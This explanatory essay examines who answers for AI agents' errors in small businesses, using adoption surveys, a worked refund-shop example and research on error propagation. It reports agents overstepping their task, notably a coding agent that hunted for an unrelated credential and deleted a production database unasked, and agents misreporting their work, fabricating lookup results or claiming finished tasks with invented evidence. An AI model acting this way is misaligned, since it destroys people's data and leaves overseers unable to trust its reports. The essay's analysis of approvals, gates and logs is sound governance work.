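# Who answers for an AI agent's errors in a small organisation

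## AI agents in small firms and what it means to answer for them

An AI agent is software built on a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions in other systems, such as sending an email, paying a refund or deleting a file. A language model on its own, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, only takes in text and returns text. To turn it into an agent, a developer adds a list of actions the model can trigger, a program that carries them out, and the credentials needed to access the other systems.

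An AI agent works in a loop. Suppose a customer emails an online shop to say that a lamp arrived broken. The agent software passes the email to the model, along with a goal, such as "resolve customer complaints", and a list of permitted operations. The model returns a request to look up the order. The software looks it up and feeds the result back to the model, which then requests the returns policy, then a payment of 40 euros to the customer's card, then an email confirming that the money is on its way. Each result shapes the next request. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as complete or when the software reaches a set limit. No person has to do anything between the customer's complaint and the payment.

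What the agent can do in that loop depends on its credentials. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act in a system, and its scope is the set of things it permits. A key whose scope is "read orders" cannot move money, whatever text the model produces. A key to the whole payment account can refund any order, as often as the software asks. In firms that run their own software the scope also settles which copy of a system a mistake lands on: production, the live system that customers depend on, or staging, the separate copy used for testing. (At the software company PocketOS, an agent deleted live data.)

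### Drafting a refund and paying one

Many shops use a language model as an assistant. For example, it drafts a reply offering a refund, and an employee checks the draft and the order before paying. If the draft is wrong, the employee can discard it. An agent with access to the payment account pays the refund itself, without an employee checking it first.

The trade publication ITWeb describes an agent that reviews a complaint, interprets the returns policy, pays the customer and closes the case within seconds. The finance team later discovers that the purchase fell outside the refund window and that the customer never sent the item back. If a model only recommends a refund, someone can step in before a mistake commits the business to an expense. That chance may be gone when the same model can issue the refund itself.

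Acting also introduces errors that drafting doesn't. For instance, if a payment request times out after the payment has gone through, an agent that tries again pays the customer twice. A goal that sounds clear can also leave a lot undecided once money is involved. ITWeb's example, "Resolve customer complaints quickly", could mean explaining the policy, sending a replacement or paying a refund, and it gives no guidance for when speed conflicts with fraud prevention. An employee reading a draft settles such questions without much thought, but when an agent acts on its own, someone has to settle them beforehand.

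### What "small" means

The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) classes a business with up to 9 employees as micro, one with 10 to 49 as small, one with 50 to 249 as medium and anything bigger as large. In everyday use, "small firm" covers both micro and small businesses. In the US, businesses with 1 to 49 employees make up 95% of firms but only 26.6% of employment, according to Federal Reserve tables reported by the trade site TechInformed.

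A small firm seldom has a security team or a risk department, and often only one person understands how its systems connect. If that person sets the agent up wrongly, nobody else is likely to notice. Among UK businesses that use AI, only 8% of micro firms and 17% of small firms have a formal written AI policy, compared with 56% of large firms.

For *AI Adoption Research*, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned a survey of 3,500 businesses with at least five staff and follow-up interviews with 100 of them. One micro business in London said its way of deploying AI was "completely ad-hoc and arbitrary" because of its size. Whoever had used the tool usually did the checking, and only a few businesses had a set procedure for it. Most adopters had bought ready-made products, many because they lacked the knowledge to build their own.

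This makes some standard advice hard to follow. ITWeb recommends that a named business owner approve the agent's purpose and limits, and that technical teams put the controls in place. It warns that the technical side may assume the business approved the agent's behaviour, while the business assumes the technology prevents anything improper. A micro firm usually has no technical team. The closest equivalent is its supplier (a company that provides the model, the agent software or the platform on which the agent acts), which has probably never seen the firm's returns policy. The same mistaken assumptions can then arise between the firm and its supplier.

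An invented online shop can serve as an example. It has eight people, so it is a micro business. Its agent answers customer email and pays about 30 refunds a day, averaging 40 euros each, or about 1,200 euros a day in total. The founder bought the agent ready-made and connected it to the mailbox, the order records and the payment account. A colleague in customer service wrote its instructions and switched it on, but nobody has the job of checking what it does.

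### How many small firms use AI, and how many use agents

Official surveys in several countries all show large firms well ahead of small ones in using AI. The US figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which covers AI use in any business function over the previous two weeks. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) and Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) both count firms that use at least one AI technology. The figures below for the European Union as a whole are second-hand, from the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Pequenas empresas adotam agentes de IA mais rápido que as grandes* (2026).

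| Source | Period | Smallest class reported | Largest class reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | to 3 May 2026 | under 20% (four or fewer staff) | 37% (250 or more) |
| ONS, UK | June 2026 | 28% (0 to 9 staff) | 49% (250 or more) |
| DSIT, UK | February to May 2025 | 14% (5 to 9 staff) | 36% (large) |
| CSO, Ireland | 2025 | 17.2% (small) | 57.7% (large) |
| Exame, EU | 2025 | 17% (small) | 55% (250 or more) |

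The gap in AI use between small and large US firms may be widening. Between December 2025 and May 2026, AI use grew among firms with at least 20 employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones. In retail, the invented shop's sector, about 14% of firms used AI. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* charts the same survey up to 9 August 2026 and shows roughly a fifth of the smallest firms using AI, compared with more than a third of the largest.

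Business groups publish much higher numbers than the official counts. The US Chamber of Commerce puts AI use among small businesses at 66%, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). Goldman Sachs found 86%, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), but it surveyed 2,473 alumni of its own small-business programme, who are not typical of small firms. The official US survey also has a weakness. Its AI supplement had a response rate of around 10%, according to Bonney, Breaux and colleagues' *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), though that still meant about 117,000 businesses. The official counts are the better guide to the share of all small firms using AI.

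These figures cover any use of AI, and most of that use does not involve an agent acting on its own. Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of firms using AI did so only to augment tasks, not to replace them or create new ones.

There is little evidence on agents themselves. DSIT asked about "agentic AI" as a separate technology, and 7% of the businesses that used AI said they had it. Since 16% of all businesses used AI, that is about 1% of UK businesses with five or more staff in early 2025. The figure rests on 59 firms, too few to break down reliably by size. It is also unreliable because few of the people DSIT interviewed knew the term, and many were unclear what technology was in the products they already used. A shop that buys customer-service software with an agent inside may well answer "no". *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), from the Department for Business, Innovation,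 Science and Trade, has since superseded DSIT's survey as the UK government's latest on AI adoption.

Other official surveys don't count agents separately. The ONS list of AI technologies ranges from large language models to robotics but doesn't include agents. Statistics Canada (2026) has a single category for "virtual agents or chat bots", which 28.2% of AI-using businesses reported. It covers both a chatbot that recites opening hours and an agent that pays refunds. The UK Business Data Survey offers only indirect evidence. Among businesses that use AI, 27% of micro firms and 57% of large ones have AI tools integrated into their existing systems, but that includes a writing assistant inside Word. Only 5% of AI-using businesses reported any automated decision-making.

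Commercial surveys suggest more activity. Exame cites an early 2026 survey by Upwork, a freelance marketplace, in which 34% of 195 leaders of small and mid-sized US companies said they were piloting agents to automate workflows. The sample is small, and a pilot can be anything from an afternoon's trial to a live system. None of these surveys gives a sound figure for how many small firms let agents take actions. Probably only a small minority do, though a firm can start in an afternoon.

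### Who answers, and who can stop it

"Who is accountable for the agent?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is who answers to the customer. In the invented example, the shop does, at least at first. A customer who was wrongly refused has dealt only with the shop and has no reason to care which company built the software. Whether the shop can then pass the cost on to its supplier is a separate question, and firms worry about it. An architecture practice told DSIT's interviewers that it did not know who would be liable if an AI tool put a mistake into a building design.

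Inside the firm, the owner of an agent is the named person who decides what it may do, can stop it and answers for it to colleagues. "Owner" here doesn't mean the owner of the company, although in a firm of eight the founder may well be both. The operator is the person who sets the agent its task and starts it. In the shop, the customer-service colleague is the operator, and nobody is the owner. If the agent pays out on a hundred expired orders, the founder can blame the colleague for writing the instructions, and the colleague can blame the founder for buying the product and giving it the key.

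The last question is who can stop the agent, which depends partly on who has the passwords. The shop's founder may be formally responsible for everything, but if a packer notices strange refunds on a Saturday and only the founder can log in to the payment account, nobody can stop the agent until the founder picks up the phone. This wait comes on top of the detection delay, which is the time between an error's first effect and someone in the firm learning of it. A useful exercise from ITWeb is to walk through a failure before switching the agent on and ask who investigates, who authorises the remedy and who can suspend the agent. The shop currently has no settled answer to any of these questions.

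A reviewer is a person who checks an agent's actions before or after they take effect. ITWeb advises showing the reviewer the proposed action, the evidence for it and any relevant exceptions, because approval can otherwise become a routine click.

A gate holds an action until a person or an automated rule allows it. The shop might set its payment system to hold every refund above 100 euros for approval. Writing "never refund more than 100 euros" in the agent's instructions does not create a gate, because the payment system would still accept a larger refund if the agent requested one. Many small refunds can also add up to a large loss, so the shop would want to limit the daily total as well. Some gates use a classifier, here a second model that reads a proposed action and allows or blocks it. Its miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share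 of harmless ones it blocks.

A log records what was done, when, with which credential and on whose instruction. The connected systems keep it, and the agent's own account does not count as a log. In the case of the timed-out payment, the agent's closing note might mention one refund where the payment provider's log has two. A log helps people find an error, but they need other tools to reverse it. One such tool for data is soft delete, which hides data at once but destroys it only after a waiting period, during which someone can undo the deletion.

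An escalation path is the written rule for when an agent or a reviewer must stop, whom they call, and who decides if that person is away. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Give Main Street Businesses Big Business Muscle* relays Harvard Business Review's advice to treat an agent like a new hire, with one narrowly defined role, a hard spending limit and a human to consult about anything outside those bounds. In a firm of eight, the hard part is finding a stand-in, because the person who decides is often also the one who understands the system.

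### Four views and what divides them

People who agree that the shop should change something disagree about where it should put its effort. Some want a named person to approve every action that matters before it takes effect. Others would have software do the routine checking and people review the unusual cases. A third group cares less about review and would limit what the agent can do and make its actions reversible, so that a missed error does little harm. Some argue that suppliers should take more responsibility, because they design the product and a shop of eight people cannot inspect it.

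Much of the disagreement is about three questions of fact. Do people catch an agent's errors when asked to approve its actions? Does a small firm have enough people to do the checking? Does anyone find the errors in time to reverse them?

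## How an agent's error spreads compared with a person's mistake

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's production database. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

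1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume (a block of storage) at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. He did not know that its scope covered every operation in Railway's interface, including deletion.
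4. The agent sent Railway a single deletion call, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production data. Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they disappeared too. The deletion took nine seconds.
6. Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

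PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of his newer customers still had active subscriptions at the payment company Stripe but were missing from the restored database, and he expected fixing this to take weeks.

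Crane is the only source for almost all of this. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026) both largely quote his post. Leib writes of 30 hours of chaos, but in Crane's post, 30 hours is how long he had waited for an answer from Railway. By then his customers were working again, with gaps in their data. The accountancy body ICAEW adds that Crane was monitoring the agent when it deleted the data, which his own post doesn't mention. Crane had contacted a lawyer by the time he wrote the post, so he had reason to stress his suppliers' failings. Who was to blame is still disputed, and Railway has since made fixes.

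The best-known part of the story is the written "confession" the agent produced when Crane asked why it had deleted the data. It lists the safety rules the agent had broken and attributes the deletion to a guess that only staging would be affected. The confession is weak evidence of the cause because the model generated it after the event, as it generates any other text, and it is not a log of what led to the call.

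An employee with the same token could have done the same damage. But an employee who got stuck on a staging task would probably have asked a colleague before searching unrelated files for another key. Looking up how to delete a volume would also have taken a few minutes, enough time to have doubts. The agent took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to step in.

### Speed and repetition

People work slowly enough that others often have time to object before a mistake spreads far. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) describes a software engineer, Chris Boyd, who gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to his messages. It sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts. A person typing messages to the wrong people would have received a complaint long before sending 500.

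An agent can also apply one wrong rule to every case. Suppose the instructions for the example shop's agent say customers have 60 days to return an item, when the limit is 30. Every run starts from those instructions, so the agent can wrongly accept every return made between day 31 and day 60, at any hour. If two employees handled refunds, one might misread the policy while the other read it correctly, and the difference between their decisions would reveal the mistake.

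A manager's experience of where staff make mistakes is a poor guide to where an agent will. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, note that language models are unreliable in different ways from people. Models fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks and react to small changes in wording. They also often misstate their confidence, so a firm can't rely on an agent to sound unsure when it is wrong.

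Like an agent, a person can repeat the same error many times. A clerk who misunderstood the returns policy in their first week may apply it wrongly for a year. Firms also had errors that spread quickly long before language models existed. An ordinary script, meaning a program that follows fixed steps, can email the wrong price to a whole customer list in a minute.

An agent can work as fast as a script, but it also improvises. A script that met a credential mismatch would normally have stopped with an error message rather than looked for another key. A faulty script also tends to make the same mistake whenever it gets the same input, so a programmer can reproduce the fault and find the line that causes it. An agent may handle one case correctly and later get a nearly identical one wrong, which a spot check can easily miss.

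### What a delay costs

For errors that repeat, a simple formula gives the firm's exposure:

**exposure = wrong actions per hour × detection delay in hours × cost per action**

Any wait for someone who can stop the agent adds to those hours.

A software vendor's executive has described two cases at large firms. In one, an agent sent 18,000 false emails in under six hours, or more than 50 a minute. In the other, an 85% discount lasted three hours. Both accounts are second-hand, and the executive has software to sell, so they illustrate how fast an error can spread better than they show how often such errors happen.

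If an agent sent 50 false emails a minute, a firm that noticed after ten minutes would have about 500 to correct. An employee who spent five minutes on each email would need 1,500 hours to send all 18,000. The loss on each discounted sale depends on the price. For a 100-euro product it is 85 euros, so 20 sales an hour for three hours would cost 5,100 euros. A real discount of that size would probably attract more buyers as word spread, and the loss would then be larger.

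The invented shop normally pays about 30 refunds a day, at 40 euros each. The table shows what three errors would cost it after an hour and after a 63-hour weekend, from six on Friday evening to nine on Monday morning.

| What goes wrong | Wrong refunds | Cost after 1 hour | Cost after 63 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent refunds old orders nobody asked about | 10 an hour | 400 euros | 25,200 euros |
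| Every normal refund is wrong | 30 a day | 50 euros | 3,150 euros |
| One normal refund in ten is wrong | 3 a day | 5 euros | 315 euros |

Ten wrong refunds an hour is eight times the shop's usual traffic, so the first row applies only to a runaway agent, such as one working back through last year's complaints. Unlike an employee making the same mistake, the agent would not stop on Friday evening.

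The error in the last row could easily be the hardest to notice, since three wrong refunds a day look like ordinary business. If nobody notices for 30 days, the shop loses 3,600 euros, which is more than it would lose by getting every normal refund wrong for a weekend.

The formula doesn't help much in a case like PocketOS, where a single action did all the damage. Crane knew about the loss within ten minutes, and knowing sooner would not have restored the data.

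### Errors that start early and surface late

Since each result in an agent's loop shapes the next request, later steps can build on a false statement that gets in early.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, measured how long such errors stay hidden. They studied 1,794 runs of coding agents, using seven models and three kinds of agent software, on 89 tasks in closed test environments. In each of the 1,184 runs that failed, they marked the error that determined the failure, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble.

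Failed runs lasted a median of 27 steps, and half had made the decisive error by step 7. The median point at which recovery became impossible was around step 12, while the first visible sign of a problem typically came around step 16. In about four in ten failed runs, the decisive error itself left no chance of recovery.

The most common cause was a false premise, which accounted for 30.7% of decisive errors. In these cases the agent acted on an assumption about the task or the system without checking it. One agent, for example, had to build a website inside a particular folder. At step 2 its command to enter the folder failed without an error message. The agent assumed the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong place. The first error message came at step 23, when the agent tried to save the finished work.

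Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a second model could detect from the first part of a run that the run was already past recovery. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it flagged at most 28.8% of the runs that were past recovery and seldom raised an alarm before a run reached that point.

The models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones probably fail less often on the same tasks. The labels look fairly reliable because, after Claude Opus 4.6 drafted them, two people independently read each failed run and settled every label.

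People make this kind of mistake too, for example when they edit the wrong copy of a document, but agents store it differently. Some agents save notes for later sessions, and Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a summary can silently turn "not checked" into "verified". In the shop, an agent might note that a customer has returned a lamp when nobody has looked in the returns bin, and that note could lead to a refund weeks later. An employee might at least remember how sure they had been.

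### When another system accepts the error

An error spreads further when the next person or system takes it as fact. This happened in customer support at Cursor, the company behind the coding agent in the PocketOS case. Fortune reports that customers asked why switching devices kept logging them out, and "Sam", the company's support AI, replied that this was expected under a new login policy. Customers had little reason to doubt an answer from the company itself, but there was no such policy, and a wave of cancellations followed.

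At Who Gives A Crap, which sells toilet paper, the error began with a typo in a company email. According to CX Foundation (2026), the email told a customer that the price would go from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24 rolls, when the new price was also for 48. When the customer questioned it, an AI agent confirmed the false figure and apologised for the unclear messaging. An employee relying on the same email might have done the same, so this case is weak evidence of a difference between people and agents. However, the price per roll appeared to have more than doubled, which might have prompted an employee to check it.

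In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how far an error could spread in six frameworks, which are software kits for building systems where several agents share the work. They gave the first agent standing instructions that contained one false statement, an outdated but plausible notice that a data source had moved. They then counted the agents that repeated the notice or relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, the error reached every agent, including in systems where one agent was a reviewer or quality checker.

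How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two of the frameworks, a central agent passes work to the others. An error planted in the central agent reached the whole system in both frameworks. When the researchers planted it in an outer agent, the infection rate was 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. Later corrections also left more work to undo. A correction at step 2 came after an average of 1 round of contaminated work, and one at step 6 came after an average of 3.9.

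How an error arrives also seems to matter. When Xie and colleagues put a bare false claim into an ordinary message, it corrupted the final result in fewer than 12% of runs in most combinations of framework and task, although in one combination it did so in 46.7%. For the shop, this suggests that a wrong returns window in the agent's standing instructions is more dangerous than the same mistake in a passing message.

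In another experiment, errors shrank as they passed from agent to agent. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains in which each agent revised earlier agents' answers on subjects from ten fields. In chains of three agents, a score for false or unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, where 0 is best and 1 is worst, while factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

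These results are probably compatible. A model can check a claim about photosynthesis against what it learnt in training, but it can't do the same for a notice about where a firm keeps its data. Much of what the shop's agent needs to know, such as the returns policy or the contents of an order, is similarly private. The chains that Jamshidi and colleagues studied also produced only text, so no agent could turn an error into a payment.

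Wang and colleagues cite a larger experiment, with 29,000 runs, in which researchers introduced faults into the messages between agents. The failures gave no immediate signal in 21% of cases. About 53% of tasks still succeeded when the agents worked in a flat group, where the right information could arrive by another route, compared with about 3% in chains and hierarchies.

A second agent may be less of a safeguard than a second person. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents using similar models can fail on the same inputs and reinforce each other's errors. Two employees can also share a misunderstanding, but they bring different experience to the job.

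### Repairs that add damage

The deletion at PocketOS was itself an attempted repair. The original problem was a credential mismatch in staging, which could have waited until Monday.

Zhao and colleagues looked at what coding agents did once a run could no longer be recovered. Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon afterwards. In another 24%, the agent spent most of the remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, typically for 21 more steps. Those runs accounted for 39% of all wasted steps in the study.

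In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed to have results or to have finished, and fabricated evidence to support the claim. Most of this fabrication began at or after the point of no return. An agent can therefore report in its closing note that a job is finished when it has failed.

Retrying can also do harm, as with the refund paid twice after a time-out. Wang and colleagues cite two recent tests of retries. In one, leading models repeated an operation that was still in progress, or that the system had delivered to them twice, in 56% to 74% of trials. In the other, a simple retry after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. A person who isn't sure whether a payment went through may also try again, though many would check the account first.

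Repair is often the right response, though. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of the successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Those recoveries took a median of 5 steps, against 12 for the failed attempts, so a long repair is a warning sign.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose that each step of a task succeeds with probability 0.99 and that no step affects the chances of another. The probability that every step in a 50-step task succeeds is then

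0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.61

so about four in ten such tasks would contain at least one error. At 69 steps, the chance of a flawless run falls just below one half. The lamp refund takes only four steps, which gives a probability of about 0.96. At 30 refunds a day, the shop would still get roughly one a day with something wrong in it.

The assumption that steps are independent is doubtful. It overestimates failures where agents notice and repair their own errors, and underestimates them where one error makes the next more likely. Wang and colleagues cite figures for a coding agent running the older model GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Part of that gap may come from task difficulty, since failed edits are more common on hard tasks. Better evidence that errors can cause further errors comes from an experiment they also cite,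 in which a model's later accuracy fell after researchers inserted wrong outputs into its history.

Wang and colleagues use a small model to show how much recovery matters. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run that already contains one has a 5% chance of failing for good. If the agent never repairs an error, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of repairing the error at each step, about 60% survive. These percentages are invented for illustration, but they show why it is hard to predict the outcome of a long task from the error rate of a single step without also knowing how often errors get repaired.

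### Warnings that agents did not use

In their main study, Wang and colleagues at Villanova University closely read 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents work together. The runs came from two public collections, and most were attempts to answer research questions. For each run, the researchers located the earliest error that led to the failure, followed it to the point where it became visible, and looked for anything along the way that contradicted it.

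In the 88 runs from the larger collection, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. Of all 95 runs, 42% began to go wrong when the agent made a bad decision despite having adequate information. Another 26% began to go wrong when the agent fabricated something, such as the result of a lookup it had never done.

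In 68 runs (72%), evidence in the run contradicted the error before the failure showed. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of them. In 60 of the 68 runs (88%), the evidence was in an agent's input and made no difference. Mostly the agents never mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on as before. In one of these, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

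Detection did not help much either. An agent, a tool or a checker flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). Some response followed in 34 runs, usually a new plan or another attempt. None fully removed the error, and only 4 removed part of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false premise behind it, so the same problem came back in another form.

Some wrong answers came from the software around the agents rather than from an agent. In one group of 58 runs, 26 ended when the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. These counts come from a text search, so they don't depend on anyone's interpretation of the runs. A firm investigating such an answer could easily blame the wrong component.

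The rest of the study should be read with more caution. A language model, Claude, did the annotation, and Wang and colleagues had no people repeat it. They compared the results with existing human labels for 88 of the runs, and the two sets agreed to within one step in 59% of cases, though the labels answer a slightly different question. All the tasks ran in sandboxes (closed test environments) and no run changed an outside system, so the study has no direct evidence about mistaken payments or deleted customer data.

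Every run in the sample failed, so it leaves out any in which an agent noticed the evidence and recovered. Zhao and colleagues studied both successful and failed runs. Visible signs of error appeared about equally often in the two groups (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones. Many agents do use warnings, and using them is strongly associated with recovery.

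Wang and colleagues also had the annotating model judge which controls could have detected each error and acted on the part of the system that the error affected.

| Control | Share of the 95 failed runs |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents did not use | 74% |
| A goal, limits and authority that stay fixed from the start of the task | 67% |
| Checking facts against the real system before acting on them | 43% |
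| A rule for stopping a run that is getting nowhere | 40% |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Automated rules on what the agent may do | 32% |
| Tests of the output | 21% |

The categories overlap, and nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place. The figure for human review is especially speculative, since no people took part in any of the runs. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

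## The view that a named person should approve what matters

Restoring an agent to an earlier state doesn't fix a fault in its plan or instructions. Someone with the authority to change those has to do it. Supporters of this view want one named person to decide what an agent may do. They also want any action that could cause serious harm to need a person's approval before it takes effect.

### Why it has to be a person

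Answering for a decision means explaining it and, if it was bad, putting it right and bearing some consequence. An agent can generate an explanation, as the one at PocketOS did, but it can't lose a job or repay money. Collard (2026), in *AI acts like an employee*, cites a rule from a 1979 internal IBM training manual: "A computer can never be held accountable." IBM concluded that a computer must therefore never make a management decision.

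Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument in February 2024, as IBTimes Australia's *AI Safety for Business* recounts. Although the small-claims ruling binds only the two sides, it fits an old principle of agency law that whoever acts through another is responsible for what the other does within the scope of the job.

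The tribunal held the airline responsible, not any individual who worked there. The argument for naming an individual is more practical. If everyone in the shop casually monitors the refunds, each person can assume that a colleague has checked them, and probably nobody has. In a 2025 survey by the software company Asana, a third of 2,025 knowledge workers in the US and UK did not know whom to contact about a problem with AI, according to ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*.

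In IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?* (2025), Nathan Olson of the advisory firm Baker Tilly recommends a collaborative model, in which people share the job, but he still wants someone accountable for each way the AI can go wrong. In a firm of eight, the same one or two people would be accountable for most of these failures.

Naming an owner only helps if that person has the power to act. "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running," says Daria Hvizdalova of the automation company Make in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*. The article adds that the owner must be able to change or suspend the workflow. However, in a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders, only 65% reported that they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately, according to EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings*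 (2026).

### Owning the process

Donna Wilczek of Basware, which sells invoicing software, argues in ITPro's article that "accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." She is opposing the tendency to look for whoever touched the work last when something goes wrong. An executive who approves an agent's role answers for its design. An employee who reviews a single exception answers only for the decision they were actually able to make.

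Suppose the shop's customer-service colleague types 60 days instead of 30 as the refund period in the agent's instructions, and the agent refunds orders that are too old all weekend. The colleague should answer for the typing error. But the founder gave the agent a key to the payment account without having anyone else read the instructions or setting any limit on refunds. On Wilczek's principle, the founder answers for the fact that one typing error could cost a weekend's refunds. If an office manager had approved one of those refunds from a message that didn't show the order date, the office manager could hardly answer for not noticing that the order was too old.

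The principle also helps the firm focus on something it can fix. A second reader or a refund limit might prevent the next error, whereas telling the colleague to type more carefully won't.

The PocketOS case shows that naming a responsible person achieves little by itself. That person needs authority over the agent, and the systems it uses must require their approval at the right points. Crane had the authority to stop the agent and, according to ICAEW, was monitoring it, but nothing at Railway required his approval before the deletion.

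### Whom managers blame

Managers disagree about who should answer for an agent, according to *The Adaptive Advantage*, a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and the research firm GBK Collective (Knowledge at Wharton, *2026 AI Adoption Report*, 13 October 2026). The survey covered 1,416 leaders and employees at US enterprises (Business Wire, *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth*, 2026).

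Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports whom more than 1,000 business leaders blamed for a consequential error. About a quarter blamed the employee using the agent, another quarter that person's manager, and another quarter the firm's risk team. Roughly one in ten blamed the supplier, and about as many didn't know. If accountability follows the process, none of the three most common answers is right in every case, because the employee is only the person closest to the mistake, and the manager or the risk team may never have approved the agent's role.

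*AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh that draws on Bloomberg's coverage, quotes Jeremy Korst, who co-wrote the survey report. He said that when he asks senior leaders who is responsible, they most often reply that they have never thought about it. According to the article, 48% of the managers surveyed let AI do the work but require a person's approval before the result takes effect. Another 35% use AI only for suggestions or drafts, and 17% let it act autonomously with monitoring or spot checks, a figure Business Wire also reports. The 48% is a share of managers, not of firms, and it doesn't measure how carefully anyone reads the requests.

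All of this comes from big companies. Business Wire describes the study as covering "major enterprises", and co-author Stefano Puntoni, in an earlier Knowledge at Wharton article, called the survey a way to gauge the views of senior leaders in large US companies. The shop has no risk team to blame, and the employee's manager is the founder, so it can settle the question in one conversation if somebody raises it.

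### Owner, operator and reviewer

The design starts by separating three jobs. An office manager who does the shop's books can serve as the reviewer.

| Role | Person | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Founder | Decides which systems the agent can reach and which actions need approval; agrees every change to its instructions; can suspend it; answers for it to colleagues |
| Operator | Customer-service colleague | Writes the instructions; starts the agent; takes over the cases it passes on; reports anything odd |
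| Reviewer | Office manager | Approves or refuses the actions that wait; compares the agent's daily list with the payment provider's log |

It matters most that the operator and the reviewer are different people. An operator who wrongly believes that customers have 60 days to return an item will write 60 into the instructions, and will then approve a refund on day 45 because it looks correct. If the office manager reviews the refund instead, they might know the real limit.

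Keeping the owner and operator separate also matters because the operator, who has a full inbox to clear, will always be tempted to give the agent more freedom. If the founder has to agree to each increase in freedom, someone with less to gain from it right away considers the risk.

In a smaller firm, one person may have to do two of these jobs. The owner can also be the reviewer without much loss, since both jobs call for caution. Someone who works alone has to do all three and gets no second opinion, so this design helps them much less.

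### Which actions should wait

Nobody could approve everything an agent does, and most of it is harmless. The owner therefore sorts actions by how large they are, how easily the shop could reverse them, and how they affect people outside it.

| What the agent does | When this applies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Acts alone | No money moves, the shop can easily reverse the action and no outsider notices | Looking up an order; labelling an email; drafting a reply |
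| Acts, then reports the same day | The sum is small, one customer is affected and the shop could put a mistake right cheaply | Refunding up to 100 euros within the 30-day window; telling a customer when a parcel will arrive |
| Waits for approval | The sum is large, the action is hard to reverse or it affects many outsiders | Refunding more than 100 euros; refunding after the window has closed; refunding the same order twice; taking the day's refunds past 1,500 euros; emailing more than ten customers; changing a price; deleting a record |

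If the tests put an action in different rows, the strictest row applies. An email costs nothing to send, but the shop can't take it back, and a message to the whole customer list could do more damage than any single refund. ITPro gives a similar example from accounting, where an agent may be safe to use for spotting invoice discrepancies but unsuitable for changing a supplier's payment details.

The payment and email systems have to enforce these rules, since an agent can ignore a line in its instructions. The checks also have to use the shop's own records. A check that reads the delivery date from the order system and applies the 30-day limit would stop the first refund caused by the colleague's typing error. The rule against a second refund on the same order would block the duplicate payment after a time-out.

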